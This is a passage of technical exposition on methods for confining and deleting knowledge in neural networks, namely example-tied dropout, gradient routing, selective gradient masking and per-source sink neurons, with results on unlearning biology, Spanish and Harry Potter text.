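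The second approach avoids the search by deciding where knowledge will go during training. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues did this with image classifiers. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them.

Example-tied dropout keeps some neurons active for every image. It also assigns each image a small set of extra neurons that are active only when that image appears in training. Features useful for many images can develop in the shared neurons, while the extra neurons can learn what is peculiar to one image. After training, the experimenters zero all the extra neurons. In these networks, a "neuron" is a whole channel, which applies the same filter across an image.

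| Dataset | Wrong labels, before | Wrong labels, after | Correct labels, before | Correct labels, after | New images, before | New images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 99.3% | 3.1% | 99.9% | 90.8% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| MNIST (digits) | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 89.5% | 89.6% |

Zeroing removed nearly all the memorised labels and slightly improved accuracy on new images. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network then misclassified were unusual or ambiguous, so it had probably memorised them too. The experiment removed all memorised examples at once and did not include retraining, so it does not show how precisely one example could be removed or how quickly retraining would restore the labels.

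### Gradient routing

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) controlled where in its network a language model learned a topic. The whole model processes every text, but during the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, they multiply the gradients by a mask. A mask value of 1 leaves a gradient unchanged, and 0 blocks it. By using different masks for different texts, they can direct most of the learning about one topic into chosen neurons and later delete those neurons.

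They first trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons and directed what the model learned from selected words in these stories towards those neurons. After training, they deleted the neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed more of the ability than leaving the labelled stories out of training did, even after the model was retrained on 64 forest stories. When all of them were labelled, leaving them out made the ability hardest to restore by retraining.

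Cloud and colleagues attribute the result to absorption. Once the reserved neurons have learned something about forests, they also help to predict unlabelled forest stories, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the model to learn the same thing. An alternative design used one module for labelled forest stories and another for everything else. It failed unless every forest story had a label, because unlabelled forest stories trained only the second module.

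The method also worsened the model's performance on other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text that the experimenters routed. The problem is clear in a larger experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues directed learning about 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They zeroed these neurons, repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary web text, then retrained it on two biology texts. The table shows how far the model's error remained above its original level.

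| Test text | After zeroing | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Zeroing alone harmed the model's performance more on ordinary text than on biology. The selective loss appeared only after the repair, when perplexity was about 20% above its original level on biology and 3% above it on ordinary text. The loss extended beyond the 20 tokens, which supports absorption.

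### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) addressed this damage by training the model to work without its reserved weights. Text labelled "forget" can change only the reserved weights. For text labelled "retain", the method sets those weights to zero, so the rest of the model must predict the text without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole model normally.

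The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and then removed its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The part of the model reserved for biology contained one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also excluded medicine, chemistry and the environment.

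Selective masking left the model worse at biology than either kind of filtering did, at any given level of error on other subjects. On related subjects such as medicine, the masked model's final error was between those of the two filtered models. Masking reduced general knowledge by as much as training with about 5% less computing would.

Shilov and colleagues then retrained the models on an equal mix of biology and other text until their error on biology matched that of an ordinary model. This took 50 steps for the model unlearned with RMU, 325 for the model trained without biology articles, and 350 for both the more strictly filtered model and the masked model. The model trained without biology articles provides a comparison that Lo and colleagues' pruning experiment lacked. The masked model relearned about as slowly as models that had seen little biology, so little of the knowledge seems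 to have survived outside the reserved weights. The masked model's slightly weaker general performance may also have slowed its relearning.

To measure how much knowledge leaked out of the reserved part, they trained small models on stories in English and Spanish, then removed the models' knowledge of Spanish. In one model, the remaining weights had learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but these models are far too small to show what would happen in current ones.

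### A removable set for each of six million articles

Reserving separate neurons for every possible removal request would soon use up the network's neurons. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) avoids this by giving each source its own combination of neurons from a common pool. The paper describes a model with 1 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia, with each of about 6 million articles treated as a source. Each feed-forward layer had 500 shared neurons, which were always active, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article's title determined which 100 sink neurons were active while the model trained on that article.

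Two articles share an average of 1.25 sink neurons per layer (100 × 100/8,000). Ghosal and colleagues argue that a fact found in only one article tends to be stored in that article's sink neurons because training on other articles rarely changes them. Once those neurons predict the fact, training does little more to store it in the shared neurons. Facts found in many articles accumulate in the shared neurons instead.

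The researchers simulated removing an article by replacing its sink neurons with those of the most similar other article. They measured recall by dividing the probability of the right answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones, after adjusting for length. Recall of facts found only in the removed article fell sharply, while recall of facts shared with other articles barely changed. The results closely matched those of a model trained without the article.

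A second model was trained on general web text and the seven Harry Potter books, with one set of sink neurons for all the books. With those neurons removed, its error on the books matched that of a control model trained without the books. Adversarial prompts recovered no more text from it than from the control, and retraining on part of the books improved both models at about the same rate. When the books were instead unlearned with negative preference optimisation, retraining reversed the effect within ten steps.

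The design did not lower average accuracy on four general tests, which was 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. However, developers must define the sources before training, and the experiments did not permanently zero any sink neurons. Each neuron in the Wikipedia model's pool is shared by about 75,000 articles. In every layer, zeroing one article's 100 neurons would therefore remove at least one neuron from about 72% of the other articles. The loss to each would usually be small, but the losses would add up over repeated removal requests.

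### Storage after ordinary training

Experiments with reserved neurons show that a network can store removable knowledge in a known place while learning other things. They don't show that ordinary training does the same, because the experimenters set the location in each case, as Boglioni and colleagues did to build LACUNA. Ghosal and colleagues' explanation depends on neurons that are inactive on most other texts. Many ordinary neurons are also inactive on much of their input, so a weaker version of the same effect may exist in ordinary training. But nothing limits such a neuron to one source, and it can contribute to several related texts, as the neurons for poems and postal addresses did in Chang and colleagues' tests.

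Maini and colleagues also examined networks trained without reserved neurons. For each image, they zeroed the most important channels one at a time until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 channels for a wrongly labelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. They concluded that a few neurons, spread over several layers, hold each memorised label. Another possible explanation is that the image itself supports the true label, so a small disturbance may be enough to overturn the wrong one wherever the network stores it.

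Another of their experiments suggests that the network stores the wrong labels redundantly across layers. They reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the frozen layers must have contained enough information to recover them.
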